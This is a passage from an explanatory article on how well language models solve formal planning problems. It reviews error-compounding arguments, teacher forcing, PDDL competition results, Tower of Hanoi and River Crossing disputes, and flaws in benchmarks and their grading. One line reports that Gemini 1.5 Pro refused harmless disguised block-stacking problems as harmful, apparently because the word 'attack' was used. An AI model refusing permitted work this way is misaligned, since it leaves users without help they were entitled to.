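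Merrill and Sabharwal's result removes an objection by proving that suitable weights exist, but training might not find them, so the result doesn't show that any actual model can plan. Classical planning in general is also PSPACE-complete, so if the usual conjectures hold, no trace of polynomial length is enough for every planning task. The same limit applies to every conventional planner that runs in polynomial time.

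### Do errors compound?

Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of neural networks, says that models which write one token after another "are doomed", according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*. The Japanese web page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* ("Autoregressive LLMs always make mistakes") reproduces posts in which he gives the argument. Let $e$ be the probability that a token takes the answer out of the tree of correct answers. The probability that an answer of length $n$ is correct is then

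$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n.$$

If a model has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step, a 200-step plan succeeds with probability $0.99^{200} \approx 0.13$. LeCun accepts that training can reduce the chance of error at each step, but says it can't eliminate the problem.

The arithmetic is right, but a smaller $e$ makes success much more likely. At an error rate of 0.1% per step, the same plan succeeds 82% of the time, and at 0.01% it succeeds 98% of the time. A long enough plan will still probably fail, but it may have to be longer than anyone needs.

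Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, identifies three assumptions in the formula: the error rate is the same at every step, errors are independent of one another, and the model never recovers from one. He proposes comparing it with a model in which a system that has gone wrong has some chance of getting back on track at each step. Suppose it goes wrong 1% of the time and, once off track, recovers 10% of the time. In the long run it will be on track with probability

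$$\frac{0.10}{0.10+0.01} \approx 0.91,$$

and this stays the same however long it continues. Miranda presents this as a hypothesis to test on systems that have a checker to tell them when they are wrong.

If a model writes a plan directly and the fifth action is impossible, it cannot recover, because the validator will reject the plan whatever comes next. If it writes a reasoning trace first, it can notice the mistake and write a different plan at the end. By LeCun's definition, a model that recovers this way never left the tree of correct answers, because what it had written could still lead to one. The argument therefore applies most clearly to models that answer without reasoning first.

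A constant, independent risk of error at each step also does not explain o1-preview's failures on long problems. The model scored 97.8% on problems with plans of at least two steps, which would put the risk at no more than about 1.1% per step. A 40-step plan would then succeed at least about 64% of the time, but the actual rate on plans of 20 to 40 steps was 23.6%. Individual steps must have become harder to get right as the problems grew, perhaps because there were more blocks to track and more ways for subgoals to interfere.

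### Does next-token training teach the wrong thing?

In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) argue that for some tasks, training never produces a good predictor. They think the argument about compounding errors misses this deeper problem because it assumes that the model has learned to predict each step well and makes mistakes only when carrying the plan out. In that case, a program that checked for mistakes and backed up could still get a good plan from the model.

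They don't object to writing one token at a time as such. The probability of any sequence can be split into a series of next-token probabilities,

$$P(r_1, r_2, \ldots, r_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(r_i \mid r_1, \ldots, r_{i-1}),$$

so a perfect next-token predictor could write perfect plans. Their objection is to *teacher forcing*, the usual method of training. When the model learns to predict the fifth token of an answer, it sees the correct first four tokens, whatever it would have written itself.

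Their example is a map on which several separate paths lead out from a start point. The model receives the connections in random order, along with the start and the goal, and has to write out the path between them. Suppose the connections are 7→4, 5→2, 2→9 and 5→7, the start is 5 and the goal is 4. The answer is 5, 7, 4. This path is easy to find by working backwards from the goal, since only 7 leads to 4 and only 5 leads to 7.

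During training, however, the model sees "5, 7" when it is learning to write "4". It can do this by looking up the connection that starts with 7, without using the goal. On longer paths the same trick works for every point after the first. Bachmann and Nagarajan call it the Clever Hans cheat, because the model picks up cues from the revealed answer. Only the first choice, between 2 and 7, requires looking ahead, and the model now has to learn that choice from a single token, with no help from the rest of the path. In their experiments, a transformer and Mamba, a different type of network, both did no better than picking a path at random when tested on new maps of the kind they had trained on.

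*The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) describes the path-star task as a counterexample to the idea that next-token prediction is enough to learn any task. The networks could in principle represent a solution, but according to *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025), it was still unknown whether they could learn one with teacher forcing.

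Bachmann and Nagarajan found that training a model to predict several tokens without seeing the earlier ones solved the problem in some settings. In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used a related method in which the model predicts the next few tokens at once during training but writes one token at a time as usual when tested. On maps with two paths, accuracy with ordinary training stayed at 50%, the same as guessing, however much data they used. Training the model to predict one extra token raised accuracy to 100%.

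They then removed the cheat by making the path branch at every point. Ordinary training began to work and improved with more data, although predicting several tokens still did better in most settings. The gain varied by task. Accuracy rose only from 60% to 65% on puzzles that require combining given numbers to reach a target, but from 10% to 87% on logic puzzles that require satisfying many conditions at once.

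To see why, the researchers analysed a simplified two-layer transformer on the smallest version of the map. Predicting an extra token gave the first layer a separate training signal to attend to the goal. The second layer could then find the point that leads there, so the model learned to work backwards from the goal. With ordinary training, the two layers had to improve together, and neither got a clear signal.

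Bachmann and Nagarajan were therefore right that next-token training can fail to teach lookahead even when the task is easy. But the same networks can learn lookahead from a different training signal, and then use it while writing one token at a time. These experiments used small networks trained from scratch on a single kind of puzzle, so they don't show that a large model trained on varied text would fail in the same way. Some developers have changed the training anyway. DeepSeek-V3, for example, was trained to predict more than one token at a time.

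## How well do recent models solve formal planning problems?

The test in which Gemini 3.1 Pro narrowly outscored the best conventional planner has two versions. In November 2025, *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp) compared GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 with a single planner, LAMA. The May 2026 version, retitled *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, added newer and older models and used three planners.

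The problems cover eight domains from the 2023 planning competition. The competition's own problems are public, so the researchers generated 45 new ones per domain in the same range of sizes. The largest Blocksworld problem has 477 blocks, far more than any in PlanBench.

Each model had one attempt at each problem and could not run code or use other tools. The prompt contained the problem in PDDL, a checklist of common mistakes, and solved examples from two domains outside the test. The planners had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per problem, and a validator checked every plan.

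| System | Solved, ordinary names | Solved, random names | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 | May 2026 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 155 | 146 | November 2025 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 157 | 93 | November 2025 |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 | November 2025 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | November 2025 |
| Best of the three planners | 234 | 234 | May 2026 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | May 2026 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 11 more of the 360 problems than the best planner, with one attempt at each problem. That is too little evidence to show which is better, but it shows that they are close.

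### Large differences between domains

LAMA and GPT-5 had almost the same total in November 2025, but they got there by solving different problems. Each domain has 45.

| Domain | Task | LAMA | GPT-5 | GPT-5, random names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | restack up to 477 blocks | 28 | 21 | 12 |
| Childsnack | make and serve sandwiches for up to 284 children, some with allergies | 18 | 38 | 33 |
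| Floortile | paint a pattern on up to 899 floor tiles | 10 | 10 | 3 |
| Miconic | take up to 470 lift passengers to their floors | 45 | 35 | 28 |
| Rovers | collect samples and send back data with up to 29 planetary rovers | 34 | 14 | 10 |
| Sokoban | push up to 78 boxes to marked squares | 21 | 15 | 7 |
| Spanner | collect spanners and tighten nuts | 15 | 45 | 38 |
| Transport | deliver packages with up to 49 vehicles | 33 | 27 | 21 |

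In Spanner, a worker walks along a one-way path to a gate with loose nuts, and can pick up spanners on the way. Each spanner works only once, so a worker who walks past too many can't tighten all the nuts. The solution is to pick up every spanner on the path, and a model that finds this strategy can solve a problem of any size.

Some planners, such as FF, estimate the distance to the goal by ignoring the facts that actions delete. This works badly here because the estimate assumes that a spanner never wears out, so one is enough for all the nuts and collecting a second doesn't appear to help. LAMA relies partly on estimates of this kind, which probably explains its poor score.

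Gemini 3.1 Pro also solved all 45 Spanner problems, while the best planner solved 38. In Rovers, Gemini solved only 16, compared with 34 for the best planner. Overall, it solved 40 more problems than GPT-5, but only two more in Rovers.

### Random names

Corrêa and colleagues also replaced every name with a random string, as in the hardest version of PlanBench. Gemini 3.1 Pro then solved 14 fewer problems, a 6% drop, which left it three behind the best planner. GPT-5's score fell by 26% and DeepSeek R1's by 41%. In 2024, random names had cut o1-preview's Blocksworld score by more than half.

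Gemini 2.5 Pro solved only nine fewer problems when the names were random, but it wrote much longer reasoning traces to solve them. It did better with random names in four of the eight domains, including Blocksworld, where it solved 28 problems instead of 21. There is no obvious reason why random names should help, so a difference of that size within one domain may be luck.

Renaming doesn't always disguise a domain. Gemini 3.1 Pro identified four of the eight from their structure alone. A domain's structure can be distinctive. Blocksworld, for example, has two actions that require the fact "hand is empty" and two that restore it. Someone who knew the domain well could spot that pattern whatever the words were.

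A model that recognises a domain despite the random names can use methods it remembers, so the test no longer measures whether it can work from the stated rules. When the names changed, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell from 104 to 97 in the four domains it recognised and from 141 to 134 in the other four. It lost seven problems in each group, so recognition doesn't explain why its score fell so little.

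This check is rough because the two groups differ in difficulty and the model may have used a resemblance to a familiar domain without mentioning it. But the model solved 134 problems in domains it apparently didn't recognise, which is hard to explain if its score comes from remembered domains.

### Long plans and shortest plans

Some of the models' valid plans had more than 200 steps, and several in the November 2025 results had more than 500. On those problems, the risk of error per step must have been far below the 1% used earlier to illustrate LeCun's argument.

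Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026) write in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* that the same models produced plans of more than 1,194 steps, but 1,194 steps is the length of the longest Blocksworld plan that LAMA found. Their own experiments, from April 2026, test whether a model's plans are as short as possible, which the 360 problems didn't test.

They gave Gemini 3 Pro Blocksworld problems in which certain goal blocks lie buried in towers, and the model has to dig them out and stack them in a given order. In most of the problems, no two goal blocks share a tower, and the length of the shortest plan then follows from a formula:

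$$C = \sum_{b \in T} 2\,d(b) + 2\,(|T| - 1),$$

where $T$ is the set of goal blocks and $d(b)$ is the number of blocks on top of $b$. Each block in the way takes two actions to move to the table. Each goal block except the lowest takes two more to put in place. In one of the smaller problems, the goal is to put block 3 on block 16. There are seven blocks on top of block 3 and three on top of block 16, so the shortest plan has $2 \times 10 + 2 = 22$ actions, and Gemini 3 Pro found it.

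| Problem set | Problems | Gemini 3 Pro, valid plans | Gemini 3 Pro, shortest plans | LAMA, valid plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One goal block, taller and taller towers | 48 | 13 | 13 | 2 |
| More and more goal blocks, one per tower | 43 | 14 | 9 | 5 |
| Everything growing at once | 33 | 16 | 16 | 7 |
| Two goal blocks per tower | 50 | 18 | 5 | 10 |

In total, the model solved 61 of the 174 problems, and 43 of its plans were the shortest possible. LAMA solved 24, and a planner that guarantees shortest plans solved almost none. Bohnet and colleagues write that models follow the theoretical optimum "with near-perfect precision". This is true for only two of the four sets, and only on the problems the model solved.

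The planners also had just 60 seconds per problem, compared with 30 minutes in the study by Corrêa and colleagues. And when every goal block is in its own tower, a fixed procedure gives the shortest plan: clear each goal block in turn, then stack it. The model seems to have followed a similar procedure, since its reasoning grew steadily, by about 47 tokens for each action in the plan.

When each tower has two goal blocks, the order of the moves matters more, and most of Gemini 3 Pro's plans were a quarter to a third longer than necessary. The results are good evidence that the model can follow an efficient procedure for hundreds of steps, but weaker evidence that it can find the shortest of many possible plans.

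### Cost and guarantees

The planner LAMA ran on a single processor core. Corrêa and colleagues cite an estimate that DeepSeek R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of memory on graphics processors, over a hundred times LAMA's memory limit. OpenAI and Google don't publish what hardware their models use, so an exact comparison of energy use isn't possible, but the researchers judge language models to be orders of magnitude less efficient than planners.

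The experiments cost only about $100 for GPT-5 and $9 for DeepSeek R1. GPT-5 answered every problem within 30 minutes, and Gemini 2.5 Pro within 10. DeepSeek R1 took more than 30 minutes on a few of the disguised problems and got all of those wrong.

A more basic difference is that language models lack the guarantees some planners offer. Some of the same researchers have since used a language model in a way that keeps those guarantees. In *LeanPlan* (October 2026), Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol write heuristics instead of plans. A conventional search program then used the heuristics to look for plans. If a heuristic never overestimates the distance to the goal, the search is certain to return a shortest plan.

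For the lift domain, Miconic, the model's heuristic was

$$h = 2w + r + f,$$

where $w$ is the number of passengers still waiting, $r$ the number in the lift, and $f$ the number of other floors the lift still has to visit. Every waiting passenger has to get in and get out, every passenger in the lift has to get out, and every floor takes at least one move to reach. The estimate therefore can't be too high. GPT-5.6 Sol also wrote a formal proof of this, which the proof-checking program Lean confirmed.

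With such heuristics for ten competition domains, the search program solved 281 of 900 problems within five minutes each. Scorpion, a leading planner for finding shortest plans, solved 221. Most of the difference came from the Spanner domain, where the search program solved 72 problems and Scorpion solved 30. The model's heuristic for Spanner counts the spanners still within reach, which lets it detect dead ends. Producing a heuristic and its proof cost about $17 and took 70 minutes per domain on average, and after that the planner needed no language model.

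*Provably Complete Generalized Planning with LLMs* (September 2026) describes a related approach in which GPT-5.6 Sol writes a program meant to produce a plan for any problem in a domain, and then a proof that it does. In 10 of 13 domains, the first draft of the program solved all the problems set aside for debugging, and in the other three it did so after one round of corrections.

Kambhampati and colleagues recommended something close to this in 2024, arguing that language models could help with planning if reliable programs checked their work. Pereira and colleagues still say that plans written by the models themselves need outside validation.

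### Small puzzles that defeated large models

In November 2025, the same month as the first results on the 360 problems, *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (Schepanowski and Ling, 2025) reported that GPT-5 had trouble with the 8-puzzle, a toy in which eight numbered tiles slide around a 3×3 frame until they are in order. The puzzle has only 181,440 solvable positions, all within 31 moves of the solution, so a search program can solve any of them almost instantly.

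The researchers gave 50 random puzzles to GPT-5 in its reasoning mode, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, without tools. The best result on a single attempt was 30%, from GPT-5 with a prompt that demonstrated a simple search method. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved one puzzle and Llama none. GPT-5 reached 68% when it had up to three more attempts. Each time, it continued from its last valid position and was given an explanation of its mistake and the length of the shortest solution. The puzzles it solved this way took an average of 24 minutes and 75,000 tokens each.

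In a final test, the researchers listed the legal moves and asked for one move at a time. No model solved a single puzzle, and every GPT-5 attempt ended because the model returned to a position it had already visited. The set-up was partly responsible, because each request showed only the current board, the legal moves and the previous move, so the model couldn't carry a plan over from one move to the next. A model that always found the shortest solution would still have succeeded, but one that finds a different roundabout route each time can easily return to earlier positions.

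GPT-5 failed at this even though it solved 57% of the much larger competition problems. One likely reason is that many of those problems can be solved one part at a time, as when a lift delivers one passenger after another. In the 8-puzzle, as in Rubik's Cube, putting one piece in place often means disturbing others.

As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published a rerun of this test on newer models. *MentisOculi* (February 2026) includes a sliding-puzzle test of Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, but the tiles are pieces of a scrambled picture, so a model could also fail by misreading the image.

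Another negative result is weaker evidence about planning than it first appears. In January 2026, *SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and GPT-oss 120B on a version of Sokoban with one box in a straight corridor. The models did steadily worse once the solution took more than about 25 moves, and the researchers suggest "a fundamental constraint on forward planning capacity".

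But a corridor requires no decisions. The model only has to work out how long the corridor is and write the same move that many times, and Monti and colleagues mention miscounting as a possible cause. Access to a conventional planner helped only modestly, which also suggests that the models misread the map, because a planner can easily solve any corridor that a model describes to it correctly. GPT-5 was on its medium reasoning setting, with a limit of 32,768 tokens. It solved 15 of 45 competition-style Sokoban problems, which are far more complicated.

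A recently published paper may test older models. In October 2026, Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues reported that the best set-up in their study solved 78% of the solvable problems when it had to write the whole plan in advance. The systems they tested recognised unsolvable problems less than 10% of the time. The models were from the generation of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, so these figures describe the technology of 2024 and early 2025.

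### Models released since mid-2026

No one seems to have published a rerun of the 360 competition-style problems on models released since May 2026, either. The closest recent tests use other kinds of puzzle. *MindTopo* (September 2026) includes planning tasks in topological puzzles, which involve things like knots and enclosures. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 49.8% of the time, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had narrowly outscored the planners on the competition problems, succeeded 4.2% of the time. In one comparison, people averaged 99.9%, and the best of 11 models, GPT-5.6 Sol, averaged 59.8%.

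*Seeing Is Not Planning* (Li, Lin and colleagues, November 2026) tested nine models on puzzles based on the game Railbound. The model sees a picture of a board and must add track, using a limited number of pieces, so that every railway car reaches the engine in the right order. It must submit the whole layout at once. A simulator then moves all the cars together, one square at a time, to check whether the layout works.

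On 200 hard puzzles, GPT-6.1 Sol solved 30.5% on the first attempt and 59.5% within five attempts, with pictures after each failure showing what had gone wrong. GPT-6 Astra solved 19.5% and 39.5%, and cost about twice as much ($332 compared with $167). None of the other seven models got above 10%. On a larger set of 1,000 puzzles, most of them easy, GPT-6.1 Sol solved 66.8% on the first attempt and 90.9% within five.

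The weaker models often failed to connect a car to its destination or broke the rules. When GPT-6.1 Sol's first layout for a hard puzzle failed, it was usually (59% of the time) because the cars collided, arrived in the wrong order or entered the wrong engine. As in the three-block Sussman anomaly, the parts of these puzzles are easy to solve separately but hard to solve together.

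## What can a planning benchmark show, and what can it not?

GPT-5 solved all 45 Spanner problems in November 2025, which shows only that it could solve those problems. People who quote such a score usually want to conclude something broader, and each broader conclusion needs evidence beyond the score.

| Conclusion | What it needs besides the score |
|---|---|
| The model solves problems like these | Enough problems, all of them new to the model, and reliable grading |
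| It has a procedure that works for the whole domain | Success at sizes well beyond the test, or the procedure itself, written out so that someone can check it |
| It can plan in new domains | Success in domains that the model has never met and cannot recognise |
| It searches | Problems that no simple recipe solves, or evidence about how the model chose its steps |
| It will plan well in the world | Success when nobody supplies a full list of facts, actions and goals |

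Even the narrowest of these conclusions is less certain than it seems, because a perfect score on 45 Spanner problems doesn't rule out a 6% failure rate. A model that fails that often still has about a 6% chance of solving all 45.

It also doesn't show that GPT-5 has a general procedure for Spanner. The model could follow a simple one, picking up every spanner on the path, or it could work out each problem separately. Asking a model for the procedure itself gives better evidence. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, wrote programs for whole domains and proofs that the programs work. This shows the model can produce a procedure, but not that it follows one when it writes a plan directly.

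On a real building site, a worker may not know how many nuts are loose, and may be able to go back for a spanner or borrow one. Spanner problems don't test planning under these conditions, because the prompt lists every fact and every possible action.

### Blocksworld needs no search

Blocksworld is probably the most popular test of planning in language models, and every solvable Blocksworld problem can be solved without lookahead, using a method that Slaney and Thiébaux call "unstack-stack" in *Blocks World Revisited* (2001). The method is to put every misplaced block on the table and then build the goal towers from the bottom up. This moves each misplaced block at most twice, and any plan must move it at least once, so the resulting plan is at most twice as long as the shortest one.

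The method is also fast. An earlier paper by the same two researchers, *Linear Time Near-Optimal Planning in the Blocks World*, showed that several such methods run in time proportional to the number of blocks. Their programs solved problems with ten thousand blocks in a second, and on average the plans were much closer to the shortest length than the worst case suggests.

A model that had learned this recipe and never lost track of a block would get full marks on PlanBench's Blocksworld problems without comparing any alternatives. It would also solve all the problems with up to 477 blocks, of which GPT-5 solved 21 out of 45. GPT-5's failures on those problems may have had more to do with keeping track of hundreds of blocks than with deciding where to put them.

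Finding a shortest plan, however, is NP-hard. Gupta and Nau (1992) proved this in *On the Complexity of Blocks-World Planning* and traced the difficulty to what they call deadlocks. Suppose A is on B and C is on D, and the goal is to have A on D and C on B. Neither A nor C can move to its goal position until the other has moved, so one of them has to go on the table first. The shortest plan therefore has three moves, or six actions. Unstack-stack puts both on the table and takes eight actions.

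With one deadlock, it doesn't matter which of its blocks goes to the table. In a large problem, deadlocks can overlap, and moving one well-chosen block to the table may break several. The hard part is finding the smallest set of blocks that breaks them all. A test of whether a model searches should therefore require shortest plans and include many overlapping deadlocks. Success on a few small deadlocks would be weak evidence of search, because a model could get them right by luck.

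In *On the Complexity of Planning in Transportation Domains* (2001), Helmert asked whether planners that all do well in a domain are strong or the domain is easy. One way to find out is to test a short program that never considers alternatives on the same problems. If it solves them all, a perfect score on those problems can't show that a language model searches.

### New problems and new names

Researchers guard against memorised answers mainly by generating new problems and changing the names. The model can't have already seen a newly generated problem with its solution. But it could still use a recipe learned from other problems in the same domain, and Blocksworld recipes have been in textbooks and papers for decades.

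A language model that solves planning problems with random names must be using the stated rules or the structure they describe, because the names carry no useful information. But a model can recognise the domain from its structure, as Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes did, and one that recognises Blocksworld can go back to unstacking the blocks and then stacking them.

Stronger evidence about new domains would come from rules that nobody had written down before the test. ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like environments, also makes the player discover the rules. At least two people without special training have solved each environment. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes how GPT-5.5, a model from earlier in 2026, detected in one environment that objects moved as mirror images. It then compared the environment to Tetris, Frogger and the Tower of Hanoi instead of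 using that observation. The test covers more than planning, because a model can fail in this way and still plan well when given the rules.

It is debatable whether a failure with changed names should count against a model, because people also reason worse without familiar content. In a task devised by the psychologist Peter Wason, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. When asked which cards they must turn over to check the rule, only about one person in ten correctly chooses A and 7. When the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over eighteen, most people see that they need to check the beer drinker and the sixteen-year-old. Psychologists dispute whether this is the same problem in different words, since one rule describes cards and the other tells people what they may do. Even so, few people would conclude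 from the card version that most people cannot reason.

Disguises can also add difficulties. Valmeekam and colleagues couldn't report a Mystery Blocksworld score for Gemini 1.5 Pro because its outputs were refusals stating that a response would be harmful. The disguised problems use "attack" to mean picking up a block, which may have triggered the refusals. In the same study, the version with random names also described the problems in PDDL instead of English, so the fall in o1-preview's score between misleading and random names reflects both changes.

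Whether the disguise is fair depends on what the test is for. A failure counts against a model's ability to work from stated rules alone, as a planner does. It means little for whether the model can plan in roughly the way people can, because PlanBench has no results from people on the same disguised problems. Success with random names is informative about both abilities.

### What Apple's puzzles showed

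*The Illusion of Thinking*, a June 2025 paper by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, reports the best-known failure of reasoning models. It tested models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini on four puzzles whose size could be increased step by step. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, using a third peg as a resting place and never putting a disc on a smaller one.

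To move $n$ discs, you move the top $n-1$ to the spare peg, move the largest disc, and then move the $n-1$ back on top of it. If $T(n)$ is the number of moves needed, then

$$T(n) = 2\,T(n-1) + 1, \qquad \text{so} \qquad T(n) = 2^n - 1.$$

Each extra disc therefore roughly doubles the length of the answer. The last column below assumes ten tokens per move.

| Discs | Moves | Tokens to write them out |
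|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | about 300 |
| 8 | 255 | about 2,600 |
| 10 | 1,023 | about 10,000 |
| 12 | 4,095 | about 41,000 |
| 13 | 8,191 | about 82,000 |
| 15 | 32,767 | about 330,000 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five discs. The reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at around seven or eight discs, and with a few more, none of their answers were right. Their reasoning traces also became shorter as the puzzles neared the size at which accuracy collapsed, although the models were well below their output limits. Putting the solution method in the prompt made little difference. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that such models "fail to develop generalizable problem-solving capabilities for planning tasks". In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, an essay in Communications of the ACM, the AI critic Gary Marcus took this as further evidence that such models cannot reason reliably beyond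 what they have seen in training.

The best-known reply, which Claude Opus largely wrote, came within days. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) objected that the experiment had treated a failure to write out a long answer as a failure to reason. Two of the models had a limit of 64,000 tokens, so they could not have written out a solution for 13 or more discs. In another person's replication, a model had written that it was stopping early to keep the answer from getting too long. Lawsen asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 discs, and they nearly always got it right, though there were too few trials for a firm result.

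The other serious objection concerned River Crossing, a puzzle in which pairs of actors and agents cross a river by boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there. With a boat that holds three people, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs. The researchers had nevertheless set such puzzles and marked the models wrong for failing to solve them.

In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the impossible crossings and the towers of more than 12 discs, but defended their conclusion. The models collapsed at seven or eight discs, where a solution takes only 100 to 250 moves, far below the output limit. With ten discs, they typically made their first wrong move within the first hundred or so moves. Lawsen had conceded that the collapse came well before the limits, and suggested that the models misjudged how much they could write. That might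 explain why an answer stops early, but not why it includes an illegal move near the beginning.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the output-limit objection. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting from where the last answer had ended. It still began to fail at around eight discs. When two copies of the model took turns and shared a record of the moves, they did worse and had trouble with as few as four discs. The two copies mostly made legal moves but went back and forth without finishing.

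On River Crossing puzzles that do have a solution, the same model succeeded with 100 pairs and a boat for four. In this version, one pair can act as the ferry, taking another pair across and returning for the next until everyone has crossed, which takes 197 crossings. Every actor is always with their own agent, so no crossing breaks the rules. The model had much more trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, though the solutions are far shorter. As in Blocksworld, the number of steps in a plan is a poor guide to how much planning it takes.

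The Tower of Hanoi is also mostly a test of carrying out a known method. The method determines each next move, so no search is needed, and the models did not have to work out the method because they could already write it as a program. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) attributes the collapse to small errors that eventually spoil any long answer. Its system splits the task into single moves and chooses each one by majority among several model answers. It solved the puzzle with 20 discs, which takes more than a million moves, without a mistake.

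As with o1-preview's long Blocksworld plans, however, a constant error rate can't fully explain the failures. Individual moves must have become harder to get right as the stack grew. With eight discs, the first mistake typically came after 40 to 50 moves. If the chance of error were constant, a model that typically made its first mistake around move 45 would finish the 31 moves for five discs only about half the time, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet nearly always finished them. Randomness in choosing each token didn't cause the failures either. When Shojaee and colleagues made DeepSeek R1 always choose its most probable next token, its accuracy collapsed at eight discs, but with the usual randomness it solved 18.2% of those puzzles.

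The finding that supplying the method doesn't help is weaker than it appears. Models already know the method for the Tower of Hanoi, so they gain little from reading it in the prompt. Shojaee and colleagues answered this objection with a less familiar puzzle, in which red and blue checkers swap places along a line. But the method they supplied for it was to try each possible move and back up when stuck. Following that method means doing the search, so having it didn't save the models any work.

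The strongest evidence about planning in "The Illusion of Thinking" was a small River Crossing puzzle with three pairs and a two-person boat. The puzzle can be solved in only 11 moves, so neither output limits nor unsolvability can explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet typically went wrong by about the fourth move. But this turned out to be a weakness of particular models, since Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with puzzles that used a two-person boat.

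Newer models may not collapse on the Tower of Hanoi either. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI called Apple's results "wrong" and attributed them to a quirk in how companies had trained models that are now obsolete. He said that models from GPT-5.5 onwards "do not suffer from this issue". The article gives no scores to support this claim, but it is plausible because the models of late 2025 had already written valid plans of more than 500 steps for other problems, which is about as long as the solution for nine discs.

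Kambhampati told Quanta Magazine that Apple had found the models' "inference horizon", the limit on how many steps their training lets them follow, and that newer models have extended it. He thinks they mostly haven't learned the underlying algorithm. Even if he is right, Bubeck could be right about the scores, because a model with a distant enough horizon would pass any test of practical length without having learned the algorithm. Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google, wants systems that can apply an algorithm reliably, whatever people call it. Judging that requires knowing how accuracy changes as the puzzle grows, which a single score doesn't show.

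### Misnamed tests and wrong answers

Two popular tests of planning, TravelPlanner and Natural Plan, mostly measure scheduling, as Valmeekam and colleagues pointed out. Natural Plan's problems are about trips, calendars and meetings. In one, you arrive in San Francisco's Marina District at 9 a.m. and want to spend at least 75 minutes with James, who will be 15 minutes away from 3:45 to 8 p.m. With more friends, the hard part is fitting the visits together. Travelling changes where you are, but nothing you do affects whether James is free.

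Some researchers see no need for a sharp line. Li and colleagues put both tests under "scheduling" in their guide to planning tests but still count them as planning, because a model has to reach a goal within constraints. Hao, Zhang and Fan (2024), in *Planning Anything with Rigor*, go further and have a language model rewrite all kinds of planning problem in one form:

$$\min_x f(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad g(x) \le 0,\; h(x) = 0,$$

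where $x$ stands for the decisions, $f$ for the cost, and $g$ and $h$ for the constraints. An ordinary solver then finds the best answer. The method worked for a coffee company's supply chain and for stacking blocks.

In the coffee company problem, each decision needs one variable, such as how many beans to ship to a roastery. In a block-stacking problem, the model has to track facts and actions at every time step and state how each action changes what is possible next. But the coffee problem leaves some constraints unstated, for example that a roastery can't roast more beans than it receives, while a block-stacking problem gives all its rules. A model may therefore do well on one kind of problem and badly on the other, and a high or low score on Natural Plan is poor evidence of how it will do on Blocksworld.

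A test can also contain wrong or ambiguous answers. La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, later added results for models released in 2026. On Natural Plan's trip problems, GPT-5.4 scored 5.3% and Gemini 3 Flash scored 98.4%. The researchers read the problems and found that the official answers count a travel day as a day in both cities, while GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini had counted it only in the city of departure.

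A five-day trip with three days in Lisbon and three in Rome is possible only if you fly on the third day and count that day toward both cities. A model that counts travel days only once will get nearly every trip wrong, however well it schedules. GPT-5.4 probably counted them this way, which would explain much of the gap. The calendar problems have a different fault, since some allow several meeting times but list only one as correct.

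A score also depends on how the researchers ran the model. In the same study, Gemini 3 Flash solved 97% of Mystery Blocksworld problems without help, while GPT-5.4 solved 33%, a smaller share than o1-preview had solved in 2024. GPT-5.4, released in 2026, is unlikely to be worse at these problems than o1-preview, the first reasoning model, so the settings may have lowered its score, for example by letting it reason only a little before answering.

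Grading is a further source of error. La Malfa and colleagues had GPT-5 mini compare each plan with the official answer, then repeated the grading three times on the same plans from GPT-5.4. The success rate varied by 6.8 percentage points on average, and by 12 on the problems about meeting friends. It varied by 6 to 10 points even on PlanBench problems, which a validator can grade with certainty. The researchers point out that a judge that can't solve a problem may not recognise a correct solution to it.

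A language model can affect the grading even when a validator checks the plans. Valmeekam and colleagues had GPT-4o mini translate o1-preview's plans into PDDL before validation, because o1-preview didn't reliably follow the required format. A translation error could turn a valid plan into an invalid one, or the reverse.

### One ability or several

Giving a single score for planning also assumes there is one thing to measure. *ACPBench Hard* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues, 2026) breaks planning into eight smaller tasks and provides a program to check the answers to each. With few exceptions, the models tested scored below 65%. The two-block problem, in which block A starts on block B and the goal is to have B on A, can illustrate all eight tasks.

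| Task | Question | An answer for the two blocks |
|---|---|---|
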